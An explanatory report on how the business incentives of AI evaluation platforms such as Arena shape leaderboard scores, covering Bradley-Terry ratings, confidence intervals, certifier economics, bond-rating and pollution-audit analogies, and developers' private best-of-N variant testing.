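# How the incentives of evaluation platforms shape which AI capability claims look credible

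## How AI models are scored and ranked

An evaluation platform is an organisation that scores or ranks artificial intelligence (AI) models for others to see. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text in response to a request, or prompt. Because nobody can tell what a model can do by looking inside it, someone has to test it on tasks and count the results. A claim that one model is better than another at writing code, for example, therefore usually rests on a score. The people who produce scores have costs to meet, customers or sponsors to keep, and reasons to want their results noticed. Those interests can affect which models look skilled, though an interest in a result is not in itself evidence that anyone distorted it.

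According to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026), customers use the scores to choose a model, organisations to buy one, investors to decide which AI company to back, and researchers to find methods worth copying. The press follows the rankings too, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites coverage in the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg. Governments also have reason to follow them, because they buy and regulate AI models.

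### Three kinds of platform

On a crowd-voted leaderboard, members of the public compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. It has imitators in narrower fields. *DSArena* (2026) describes two of them, Copilot Arena, which runs the comparisons inside programmers' code editors, and SciArena, which collects votes on answers to scientific questions. It also introduces a third, for data analysis.

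In a public competition, an organiser sets a task, fixes the rules and scores whatever the entrants submit. Language researchers were holding such contests for text search and machine translation decades ago. Models can also compete head to head. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) had 39 models play one another at chess, draughts and other games, and used the results to give them ratings like those of human chess players.

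The remaining kind of platform is the developer itself, the company or group that builds the model. Developers run tests in house and publish the scores, typically on the day of release. Many of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observe in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that sets out Arena's method, that fixed tests are the most common kind partly because they are cheap and easy to repeat. This makes it easy for outsiders to check a result, and just as easy for a developer to run the test many times before publishing anything.

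Chiang and colleagues also explain why they wanted an alternative to tests with fixed questions. Such questions leak into the text that developers train their models on, so a model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Multiple-choice questions poorly represent what people ask chatbots, and many real requests have no single right answer to check against.

Arena began as an academic answer to these problems from LMSYS, a collaboration between UC Berkeley and several other universities. In May 2023 its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes gathered in a week. Vicuna, which LMSYS had built, came first. Voters could not see the models' names and the team released the voting data, so there is no particular reason to suspect the result, but LMSYS was ranking its own model against others from the first week. On 22 November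 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and more than nine million votes (Arena, 2026). By then the project had become a company, which according to Arena's *FAQ* supports itself by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

### From votes to scores

Each data point on Arena is a battle between two models chosen by the platform. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, a visitor types a prompt and receives two answers side by side, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, calling it a draw or rejecting both. The models' names appear after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores out of ten because thousands of strangers would never agree on how to score answers, and they found that the crowd's votes agreed well with the judgments of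 expert raters.

The obvious way to rank the models would be by the share of battles each has won. But a mediocre model that mostly met weak opponents would then beat a good one that mostly met strong ones. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives each contestant *i* a single number for strength, Rᵢ, and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at

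P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)).

Two equally strong models each win half the time against each other. Win rates depend only on the difference between the two models' strengths, so adding the same amount to every model's strength leaves them unchanged, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

The platform can't observe the strengths directly, so it estimates them by maximum likelihood, finding the set of strengths that makes the actual votes most probable. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. The best-fitting strengths put A above B by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41, and B above C by the same amount. The formula then predicts that A would beat C about 69% of the time, even if they have never been compared. With hundreds of models, a computer fits all the strengths at once. LMSYS's December 2023 update, *Chatbot Arena*,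 counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

The same update explains why Arena had just given up Elo, the rating system used in chess. Elo adjusts a rating after every game and gives recent games more weight, which suits human players, who improve and decline. A language model normally doesn't change after release, so old votes are as good as new ones. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can alter it without notice. When LMSYS began to list the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 separately, the older one scored 1201 and the newer 1152. The team could not say whether GPT-4 had got worse. The voters might have changed in the meantime, or the older version might have scored higher because it was retired before stronger opponents arrived.

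The estimates depend on three assumptions, which Singh and colleagues set out. One is unbiased sampling, which means the battles behind a score must be a fair sample of the model's performance. If somebody keeps the good results and drops the bad ones, the score goes up while the model stays the same, and this is the main charge in their audit of Arena. Uneven numbers of battles are a less serious concern. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a study in which Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had played about equally often, and in which a newcomer could look stronger than it was. Arena weights its data to allow for this, and its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that the scores stay unbiased however often each model appears. Weighting can correct for the platform's choice of pairings,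 but it cannot make a thousand votes as informative as fifty thousand or undo a choice that a developer made after seeing the results.

Another assumption is transitivity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Singh and colleagues illustrate its limits with three players. Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis. Tom can probably beat Ronald at chess, but we can't infer who would win at tennis. Prompts on Arena range from computer code to short stories, and the mix changes from year to year, so a model that retired in 2024 was judged on a somewhat different set of tasks from one that arrived in 2026.

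Finally, the comparisons must connect all the models. However the models are split into two groups, each group needs at least one win over the other. If one group won every battle between them, a wider gap between their scores would always fit the votes better, so the calculation would never settle on an answer.

### What a gap in points is worth

Arena converts the strengths to the rating scale used in chess. *ArtifactArena* (2026) gives the usual conversion, which multiplies each strength by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adds 1000. A model that leads another by D points has a 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) probability of beating it, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

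| Lead in points | Expected win rate of the higher-scoring model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reads Arena's scale differently. It uses the constant *e* where the chess formula has 10, which turns a 100-point lead into a 56% win rate. On this reading, small gaps would imply win rates even closer to 50%. The reading may come from Arena's description of its scores as coefficients multiplied by 400, with 1000 added, but Arena's launch post used base 10, as chess does.

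Differences in rank near the top of Arena's leaderboard mean little. In March 2026, Hays and colleagues noted that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth about 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points. The gap has since narrowed. On Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, the leader had 1526 points and the twentieth model had 1487, which gives the leader an expected win rate of 56%. Its expected win rate reached 58% only against models ranked about fiftieth. In the software and IT category, the top two models were one point apart (Arena, 2026).

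In a blind comparison of the first- and twentieth-ranked models, people would prefer the twentieth model's answer about 44 times out of 100. Few people would probably notice if one model replaced the other, even though their ranks make them sound like different classes of product.

Two models can split votes almost evenly and still differ widely in ability. If most visitors ask things that both models handle well, the vote will be close even if one model is far better at something hard. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were 25 points apart on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, which implies a vote split of about 54% to 46%. In the chess ratings of *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, the Gemini model led by 333 points, which on the usual scale means it should score about 87% against the Claude model. The settings may have differed, and chess is not a common use of language models, but the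 size of a lead clearly depends on the test as well as on the models.

### Confidence intervals, and what a rank leaves out

A score computed from votes is an estimate, and another batch of votes would have given a slightly different one. A confidence interval puts a range around the estimate. The usual level is 95%, meaning that if one collected new votes and recomputed the range many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value.

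The interval narrows slowly as votes accumulate. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calculates, using a deliberately cautious bound, that detecting a 50-point difference between two models from their win rate alone takes 356 games. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a 10-point difference would take roughly 9,000. Hays and colleagues find that Arena typically has tens to hundreds of votes for any one pair. Its ratings are more precise than those votes alone would allow because the Bradley-Terry model also uses each model's results against many other opponents. On the November 2026 table, a model with 819 votes had an interval of plus or minus 21 points, and one with 194,909 votes had plus or minus 3.

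A model's rank does not show how uncertain its score is. Two models on that table had the same score, 1485. The OpenAI model, ranked twenty-third, had almost 44,000 votes and an interval of 4 points either way, while the model ranked twenty-fourth, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had about 4,000 votes and an interval of 10 points either way. Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank to show this uncertainty. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose interval extends above the lower end of its own. The spread ran from 13 to 34 for the OpenAI model and from 9 to 50 for the Moonshot model.

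The ranking no longer allows ties. Chiang and colleagues originally proposed ranking one model below another only when their intervals did not overlap, so that models the votes could not separate would tie. Under that rule, three models would have tied for first in November 2026. The current table lists a single model in first place and shows the uncertainty in a second column, which is easy to omit when quoting the result.

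The confidence intervals account for random variation in which votes came in, but not for differences between the voters and the people who will use the model, or for a developer publishing only its best result.

### Skill, luck and skill at the test

A model can score well because it is better at the work people want done. It can also score well by luck. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model on Arena, the copies finished 17 points apart, with four other models between them. Or a model can be good at the test and not much else, like a pupil who has practised on past papers. Collecting more votes reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct for this narrow skill, because the new votes are based on the same kind of question.

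Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which has models on Arena, tested whether training on Arena data improves a model's results on Arena prompts. They trained three versions of a small language model that differed only in the share of training data taken from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts drawn from Arena. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a benchmark unrelated to Arena, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

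The Arena data more than doubled the win rate on Arena-like questions but did not improve results on MMLU. The experiment was limited because it used small models and had another language model, GPT-4o, judge the responses in place of human voters. MMLU is also an odd way to measure conversational skill, since it is a multiple-choice exam. A model could become more helpful to Arena users, and to similar people elsewhere, without answering more MMLU questions correctly. That would be a real but narrow gain in skill. Researchers would need to test the model with new users and different prompts to distinguish such a gain from familiarity with Arena.

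## Who pays the evaluator

Arena had no revenue for its first two and a half years, according to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. It still had to pay for computing, because every battle needs answers from two models. Some of the money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anjney Midha of that firm set up a legal entity for the project and gave it grants before the founders had committed to starting a company, according to *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, Latent Space's interview with Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos.

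Arena, then called LMArena, announced in April 2025 that it was becoming a company. It admitted that it hadn't fully worked out a business model, but it expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations that would speed up their development. It also promised that the leaderboard would never favor or disfavor any developer. A month later investors put in $100 million. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that the money would go mainly to the computing behind users' free chats.

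In September 2025 Arena began selling a service called AI Evaluations. Its sales grew quickly, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) describe the two more funding rounds that followed.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Money raised | Valuation |
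|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | none | $100 million | $600 million |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | $30 million | $150 million | $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | $100 million | | |
| October 2026 | over $100 million | $200 million | $3.1 billion |

An annualised figure scales recent sales up to a full year, so $30 million a year means $2.5 million a month. In *Benchmarking and Advancing the Progress of All AI Models*, Senkut, Deng and colleagues expected Arena to pass $25 million in revenue by the end of 2025. They work for Felicis, which co-led the January round. Their figure is almost certainly also annualised, since the service had been on sale for only about four months.

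Arena's October valuation was about 31 times its annualised revenue, if that revenue was close to $100 million. Investors who pay that much need sales to keep growing, so Arena has a reason to find more customers or sell more testing to existing ones.

Some of the investors also own parts of the companies that Arena ranks. Lightspeed, which co-led the October round, led a large investment in Anthropic in 2025. Khosla Ventures, which also invested in the round, was an early backer of OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, so the investors don't all gain from the same winner. TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* raises the more direct question of whether Arena has a conflict of interest in taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None of the three appears in the published lists of Arena's investors, so they presumably pay Arena as customers.

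### What Arena's customers buy

LMArena announced that it would offer businesses and AI developers "comprehensive evaluation services grounded in real-world human feedback." A customer gets an analysis of how a model did with Arena's users, samples of the users' feedback, and a committed delivery date.

Arena's customers pay for what they use instead of a flat subscription. According to Sacra, whose account rests partly on its own estimates, the bill depends on how many battles, votes and prompts a customer uses. Suppose a developer wants 3,000 votes on each variant of a new model. At a fixed price per vote, Arena would earn 70% less if the developer tested three variants (9,000 votes) than if it tested ten (30,000 votes).

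Arena's published rules don't list a price, but a rough estimate is possible. Senkut and colleagues counted more than four million comparisons a month, or about 48 million a year, so revenue of $100 million would come to about $2 per comparison. Traffic has grown since that count, which lowers the average. But many battles don't include a paying customer's model, so a paid vote probably costs more than the average.

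Singh and colleagues want a limit on how many unreleased variants a developer may test in private. If Arena sells those tests by the vote, such a limit would cut its income. Arena's pages nearly confirm that it sells them this way. When Arena announced the paid service, it promised to use the same method for every model, including those "awaiting release". It also promised flexible pricing for non-profits and for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. This implies that other customers pay full price. Arena also describes the paid evaluations as a way for customers to shape and improve their future products.

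But Arena was testing unreleased models long before it sold anything. LMSYS (2024) published the procedure in March, and in 2025 LMArena wrote that it was doing its best to honour every request. Arena's current rules still offer private testing and mention no fee. Angelopoulos has said that Arena evaluates models staged for release for free.

Sacra says more definitely that developers pay before release to test checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved during training. This is compatible with what Angelopoulos has said, because a developer might pay for dozens of tests while it builds a model, then get the last one free when the finished model is about to join the leaderboard. If so, a limit that covered only finished candidates would cost Arena nothing, but it would achieve little, because the developer could still use paid tests to decide which candidate to submit. A limit on all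 private tests would restrict that choice, but it would also reduce Arena's sales.

Payment may also buy speed. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the company said any developer could submit as many variants as it wanted if Arena had the capacity. Paying customers have a delivery date. A rating needs at least 1,000 votes, so Arena has to collect them by that date. When votes are scarce, it would have to show the customer's model more often or make someone else wait. This would not change the score itself, but a developer that gets its results sooner can fit in more rounds of testing before a launch.

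Angelopoulos has also said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply the human judgments that developers use in training. So at least part of Arena's income comes from developers' budgets for improving their models. A customer that learns what Arena's voters like can raise its public score without any favour from Arena.

### Other ways to fund an evaluator

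Design Arena, which ranks models on visual work such as websites, logos and video, comes close to being a direct competitor to Arena, although The Next Web wrote in June 2026 that Arena had none left. Sacra estimates that by July 2026 Design Arena had about ten employees and was earning $60 million a year, mostly from a small number of large AI developers. They buy private evaluations, data on users' preferences and benchmark results for launch day. A developer that orders a result for launch day presumably hopes for one it can announce. Because a few customers provide most of its revenue, Design Arena has more to lose from angering one of them than a platform with thousands of small accounts would.

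Yupp, a competitor of Arena, opened in June 2025 with money from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz (SiliconANGLE, *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform*, 2025). The same firm backed Arena. Yupp gave people free answers from hundreds of models and encouraged their feedback with rewards tied to cryptocurrency. It closed in March 2026. In TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching with $33M*, the founders said they had not found a strong enough market. According to CryptoRank's *Yupp.ai Shutdown*, Yupp's business was to sell the crowd's preferences, but AI developers had come to prefer judgments from experts. Yupp's investors paid for the rankings in the meantime, but they needed developers to become customers because a leaderboard that the public reads for free has few other sources of income.

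Scale AI can fund its leaderboards by selling human feedback and labelled data to AI developers. In September 2025 it launched SEAL Showdown, a ranking based on votes from people in more than 100 countries. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that the voters are unpaid but get free use of expensive models. Scale has an incentive to please the developers that buy its data, but it could also gain from exposing weaknesses that its data might fix. Meta, which bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, builds models itself and is among the developers with most to gain from a good ranking.

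Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and publishes the results beside each model's price and speed. It sells a product to businesses, and its founders have said that it also does private benchmarking for AI companies but that nobody can pay to appear in the public tables. Businesses want the ranking to be right because they bear the consequences of choosing a bad model, so being paid by them gives Artificial Analysis a better incentive to rank accurately than being paid by developers would. For private benchmarking, however, its customers are AI companies, like Arena's.

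Epoch AI and METR are non-profit research groups funded mainly by grants and donations. Epoch AI tracks trends in AI and runs benchmarks, and METR tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Many of their donors give because they worry about the dangers of advanced AI. Such donors might welcome evidence that models are quickly becoming more capable. That could tempt a grantee to overrate all the leading models, but it gives the grantee little reason to favor one developer over another. Developers can still have some influence over groups funded by grants. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. An evaluator also needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and it may hesitate to publish something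 that would make the developer refuse next time.

### What economists expect of a paid certifier

Economists have studied this problem in other markets, where a seller knows more than buyers and pays an outsider to vouch for its product. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) examines how much a certifier would choose to tell buyers. In his model, the certifier can measure quality perfectly and never lies. It announces a fee and a rule for what it will disclose, and each seller then decides whether to pay.

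Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to a buyer, and only the seller knows how much. A certifier gives the same certificate to every seller who pays. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, since any seller with a decent product would have bought one. They will pay $50, the average value, for a certified product. Every seller, including those with the worst products, is therefore willing to pay the certifier almost $50. The certifier takes nearly all the money in the market, and buyers know no more than before.

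The certifier would earn less by reporting the exact quality, because sellers of poor products wouldn't pay to have it revealed. The best single fee would be $25, which only sellers in the better half would pay, so the certifier would make $12.50 per seller on average. Lizzeri shows more generally that a certifier with no competitors reveals as little as it can, while competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

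This model applies better to private tests, where a developer can withhold a bad result, than to Arena's public leaderboard. The leaderboard gives detailed scores, and a developer doesn't have to buy a certificate to appear on it. The model also shows that a certifier can leave buyers uninformed without lying.

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp were less hopeful about competition in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). They modeled credit ratings, the grades that agencies such as Moody's give bonds based on how likely the borrower is to repay. Every agency in their model is honest, but its estimate contains some error. The company selling the bond can collect several ratings and publish only the best, which investors take at face value.

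If a bond is simple, the agencies will agree and the issuer gains little by shopping around. Agencies disagree more about complex bonds, so the issuer gains more by picking the highest rating. If two independent ratings of a bond each have a typical error of 10 points, the higher one will be about 5.6 points too high on average. If the typical error is 1 point, the excess is about half a point. More agencies give the issuer more ratings to choose from, so competition makes the published ratings worse. The buyers in Lizzeri's model, by contrast, know the certifier's exact rule and allow for what they haven't seen.

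Different tests often rank AI models differently, so a developer can announce its result on whichever leaderboard its model places highest. The announcement will make the model look better than it is, even if every leaderboard is run honestly. Readers can guard against this by looking up the model's other results, but only if they know which other tests it took and those results are public.

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro allow the agencies to lie. An agency gets its fee only if the issuer accepts the rating, and some investors trust whatever they read. If it inflates a rating and the bond then fails, the agency loses its reputation and the future business that goes with it. Put simply, inflating a rating pays when

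extra fee > chance of exposure × value of the future business at risk.

If inflating a rating earned the agency an extra $1 million fee, and exposure would lose it $20 million of future business, the agency would gain by lying whenever the chance of exposure was below 5%. Bolton and colleagues find that ratings inflation is more likely in a boom, when failures are rare and many investors trust the ratings. Competition can also do harm, because the issuer can take its business to a more generous agency.

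### When reputation is enough

The same inequality also gives a reason to trust a paid rater. A rater that expects to stay in business for decades has a lot to lose, and if outsiders can catch it cheating, a single fee won't be worth the risk. LMArena made this argument when it became a company, writing that neutrality would always be essential to its success. A high rank is only worth advertising if people believe it, and Sacra agrees that the paid service would lose value if developers came to see the rankings as something to buy.

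A developer that pays for private tests to improve its models has another reason to want accurate results. If it's trying to learn which of two variants people prefer, an inflated score for the worse one would lead it to release the wrong model. The developer and the public both benefit from accuracy until the developer wants to publish the result.

There is some evidence that concern for reputation can restrain evaluators who have a conflict of interest. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison, in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation* (2003), examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and Standard & Poor's. If the agencies were protecting valuable clients by delaying bad news, the prices of those clients' bonds should have fallen well before the downgrades. Covitz and Harrison found no such pattern and concluded that concern for reputation outweighed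 the conflict of interest. But they studied ordinary corporate bonds, whose market was full of professional investors who could compare a rating with the price. A few years later the same agencies gave top ratings to complicated mortgage securities that failed in large numbers.

How carefully a rater protects its reputation also depends on what it expects to earn later. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines the growth of a third agency, Fitch, as a competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Where Fitch was stronger, the two leaders' ratings rose and became less accurate predictors of default. One explanation is that an agency protects its reputation less carefully when competition reduces the future business it can expect.

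Arena's incentives are mixed. It has a dominant leaderboard and a valuation that assumes many years of growth, so a scandal would be expensive. It also publishes its ranking code and some of its data, which makes a manipulated score more likely to be noticed. However, an inflated chatbot score is harder to detect than an inflated bond rating, because a chatbot has no clear failure comparable to a default. Users may be a little disappointed and blame their own prompts. Arena's revenue also seems to come from a small group of developers, any of which could spend its money elsewhere. Finally, a practice damages Arena's reputation only if people regard it as wrong. If Arena's rules openly permit a practice that favours heavy users of its service, it can follow those rules without losing any reputation.

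### Bond ratings before and after 1974

For most of the twentieth century, investors paid for credit ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. In the early 1970s the agencies switched to charging the issuers, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. A common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share a manual that only one of them had bought. A free public leaderboard has the same trouble charging its readers.

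Moody's started charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, and this gap made a natural experiment possible. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of several hundred company bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a change in how risky the companies were can't explain a difference between the ratings.

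While investors were still paying Standard & Poor's, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference vanished. They rose only for bonds where the agency had more reason to be generous, either because the issuer was likely to pay larger fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker. If Standard & Poor's had merely changed its general standards, or learned more from issuers once it was working for them, its ratings of other bonds would probably have risen too.

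The study is good evidence that the source of payment can affect a rating, but it covers a single switch by one agency and doesn't establish which ratings were more accurate. Standard & Poor's may have been too strict before 1974. The study also concerns ratings that analysts decide by judgment. Arena computes its scores from strangers' votes with a published formula, so its staff have much less room to favour a customer when scoring a particular model. They have more discretion over the rules, including how many private tests to allow and how often to show each model.

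No published study appears to show that paying Arena raises a developer's score. A researcher could look for such an effect much as Jiang and colleagues did, by comparing a developer's results on Arena with its results on other tests before and after it became a customer. The researcher would need to know who the customers are and when they started paying. Even then, a rise in the score might only mean that the service works, because customers buy it to make models that people like better.

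### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to repair such a market comes from a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, India. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year, and the plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the trial, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan conducted with the state's regulator.

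The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly picked 233 of them for a new system and left the rest as they were. The 233 plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated the readings at a random 20% of the sites. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

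Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from picking more honest auditors. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

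The trial was randomised, so it gives firmer evidence of cause than the history of bond ratings. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed. An evaluator that adopted only central payment might get much less of the benefit.

The Gujarat auditors' misconduct was also cruder than anything publicly documented about AI leaderboards. Many seem to have made up readings or never taken them, whereas the complaints about Arena concern real votes. The repeat measurements worked because smoke contains a definite quantity of particles that a second engineer can measure. The nearest equivalent for AI models is for a second organisation to rerun a benchmark with fixed answers. A voted score is harder to check because a different crowd may honestly prefer a different model, but a platform could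 still collect new votes on a model after its release.

Random assignment would be the hardest part to copy in AI evaluation. Gujarat's factories had to accept whichever auditor they were assigned because the law required an audit and the regulator could close a plant. An AI developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can usually decline the test and publish its own results.

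## Testing many versions in private and releasing one

Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate versions of its new model. They may differ in the data or settings used in the last stage of training, or only in the random numbers used to start training. Singh and colleagues note that these versions tend to be about equally good overall but do better on different tests, so choosing one involves a compromise.

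A developer can choose which model variant to release by testing several privately on Arena. It enters them under code names, visitors vote on them in ordinary battles, and only the developer sees the scores. The developer then releases the highest-scoring variant and drops the others. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of variants.

Even if every vote in this process is real and every calculation is correct, the released model will tend to score higher than a variant picked at random. The gain comes partly from luck and partly from finding a better variant. Arena and its critics disagree about how much is luck and whether the rest is a problem.

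### Why the best of several scores is too high

An Arena score is the model's true strength plus random error. Suppose a developer enters ten identical variants whose true score is 1200. Their measured scores will differ only because of this error, and the variant with the luckiest votes will score highest. If each has a 10% chance of scoring 1213 or more, the chance that at least one of them will is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

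If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of N scores will on average be

μ + c(N) × σ.

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores scatter. About two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean. The multiplier c(N) depends only on the number of variants, and Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact formula for it:

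c(N) = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The formula reflects that any of the N variants could come top, that the winner scores x with density φ(x), and that the other N − 1 must all score below x.

| Variants tested, N | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, c(N) | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

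The first few variants matter most. A developer gains 1.54 standard deviations by testing ten variants instead of one, but only 0.71 more by testing another forty.

How many points this is worth depends on σ, which has two sources. One is noise, the scatter that comes from having a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues calculate that against evenly matched opponents the noise has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes. That comes to 10 points for 1,200 votes and 6.3 points for 3,000. The other source is the true spread, meaning how much the variants really differ in strength. The two combine as squares:

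σ = √(true spread² + noise²).

More votes reduce the noise but have no effect on the true spread.

### What the audit found

Eight of the thirteen researchers behind the audit, including the first four named, worked for Cohere, and some of them had submitted its models to Arena. In late 2024 they thought Arena was showing one of those models too rarely. When they asked the organisers why, they learned that some developers were testing several variants in private. Cohere stood to gain from any finding that its rivals' ranks were inflated, which is a reason to read the argument carefully. But the researchers published the code names they found and invited developers to correct them.

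The audit drew on about two million battles and covered 243 models from 42 developers. Arena removes private variants from the data it releases, so the researchers looked for them on the site. Between January and March 2025, they ran a script that took part in about 150 battles a day and prompted the models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes once a model has revealed its identity, so the script should not have affected any model's score.

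In 5,864 battles on the main leaderboard, the researchers used the script to find 27 private variants apparently from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Cohere had four, which the researchers had entered for their own experiments. They found none from academic labs. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

Meta tested 27 variants just before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Singh and colleagues report that it then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard. That model was not the version of Llama 4 that Meta offered for download.

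The counts rely on the models' answers about who made them, and those answers can be wrong. Several of Arena's own experimental models identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by hand. One variant attributed to Amazon named Amazon only three times. The evidence for Meta is stronger, since 17 of the 27 variants identified themselves as Meta's at least ten times each. But seven others, named unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, did so no more than four times each. Arena probably showed them much less often, in which case Meta would have had few votes to judge them by.

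A bigger limitation is that the researchers never saw the private scores, so they can't show that Meta released its highest scorer or that all 27 variants were candidates for the same release. Llama 4 came in more than one size, and a developer may also test a variant only to find its faults. The audit does establish that Arena allowed developers to use private scores to choose which variant to release, and that a few developers ran enough tests to benefit from doing so. It doesn't show that they chose this way, but it seems likely, because choosing between variants is an obvious use for a private score.

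Singh and colleagues also point to rapid turnover at the top of the leaderboard. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model led the next day. Google can't have built a new model in a week, so it must have had more than one version in progress. This could mean that Google was testing versions privately in parallel, or just that it updates its models often.

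### The simulation and the live trials

Without the private scores, the researchers had to estimate the gain indirectly. In one simulation, they drew variants' scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200 and kept the highest, repeating this 100 times for each number of variants up to 50. They report that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. But an appendix to the same version of the paper gives a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, and the two figures can't both come from the same simulation. Neither figure appears in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

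By this formula, a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27. A standard deviation of 65 is hard to believe, because versions of a single model would have to differ more than the best models of rival companies do. In November 2026, only 39 points separated the first model on Arena's text leaderboard from the twentieth. A standard deviation of 27 is more plausible, but the researchers did not measure the standard deviation in either case.

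They also ran two live trials on Arena with real models. One was the test with two identical copies already mentioned, which used Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. They didn't tell Arena the copies were identical, and they entered only two to avoid taking up more of the volunteers' time. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with an interval of about 21 points either way.

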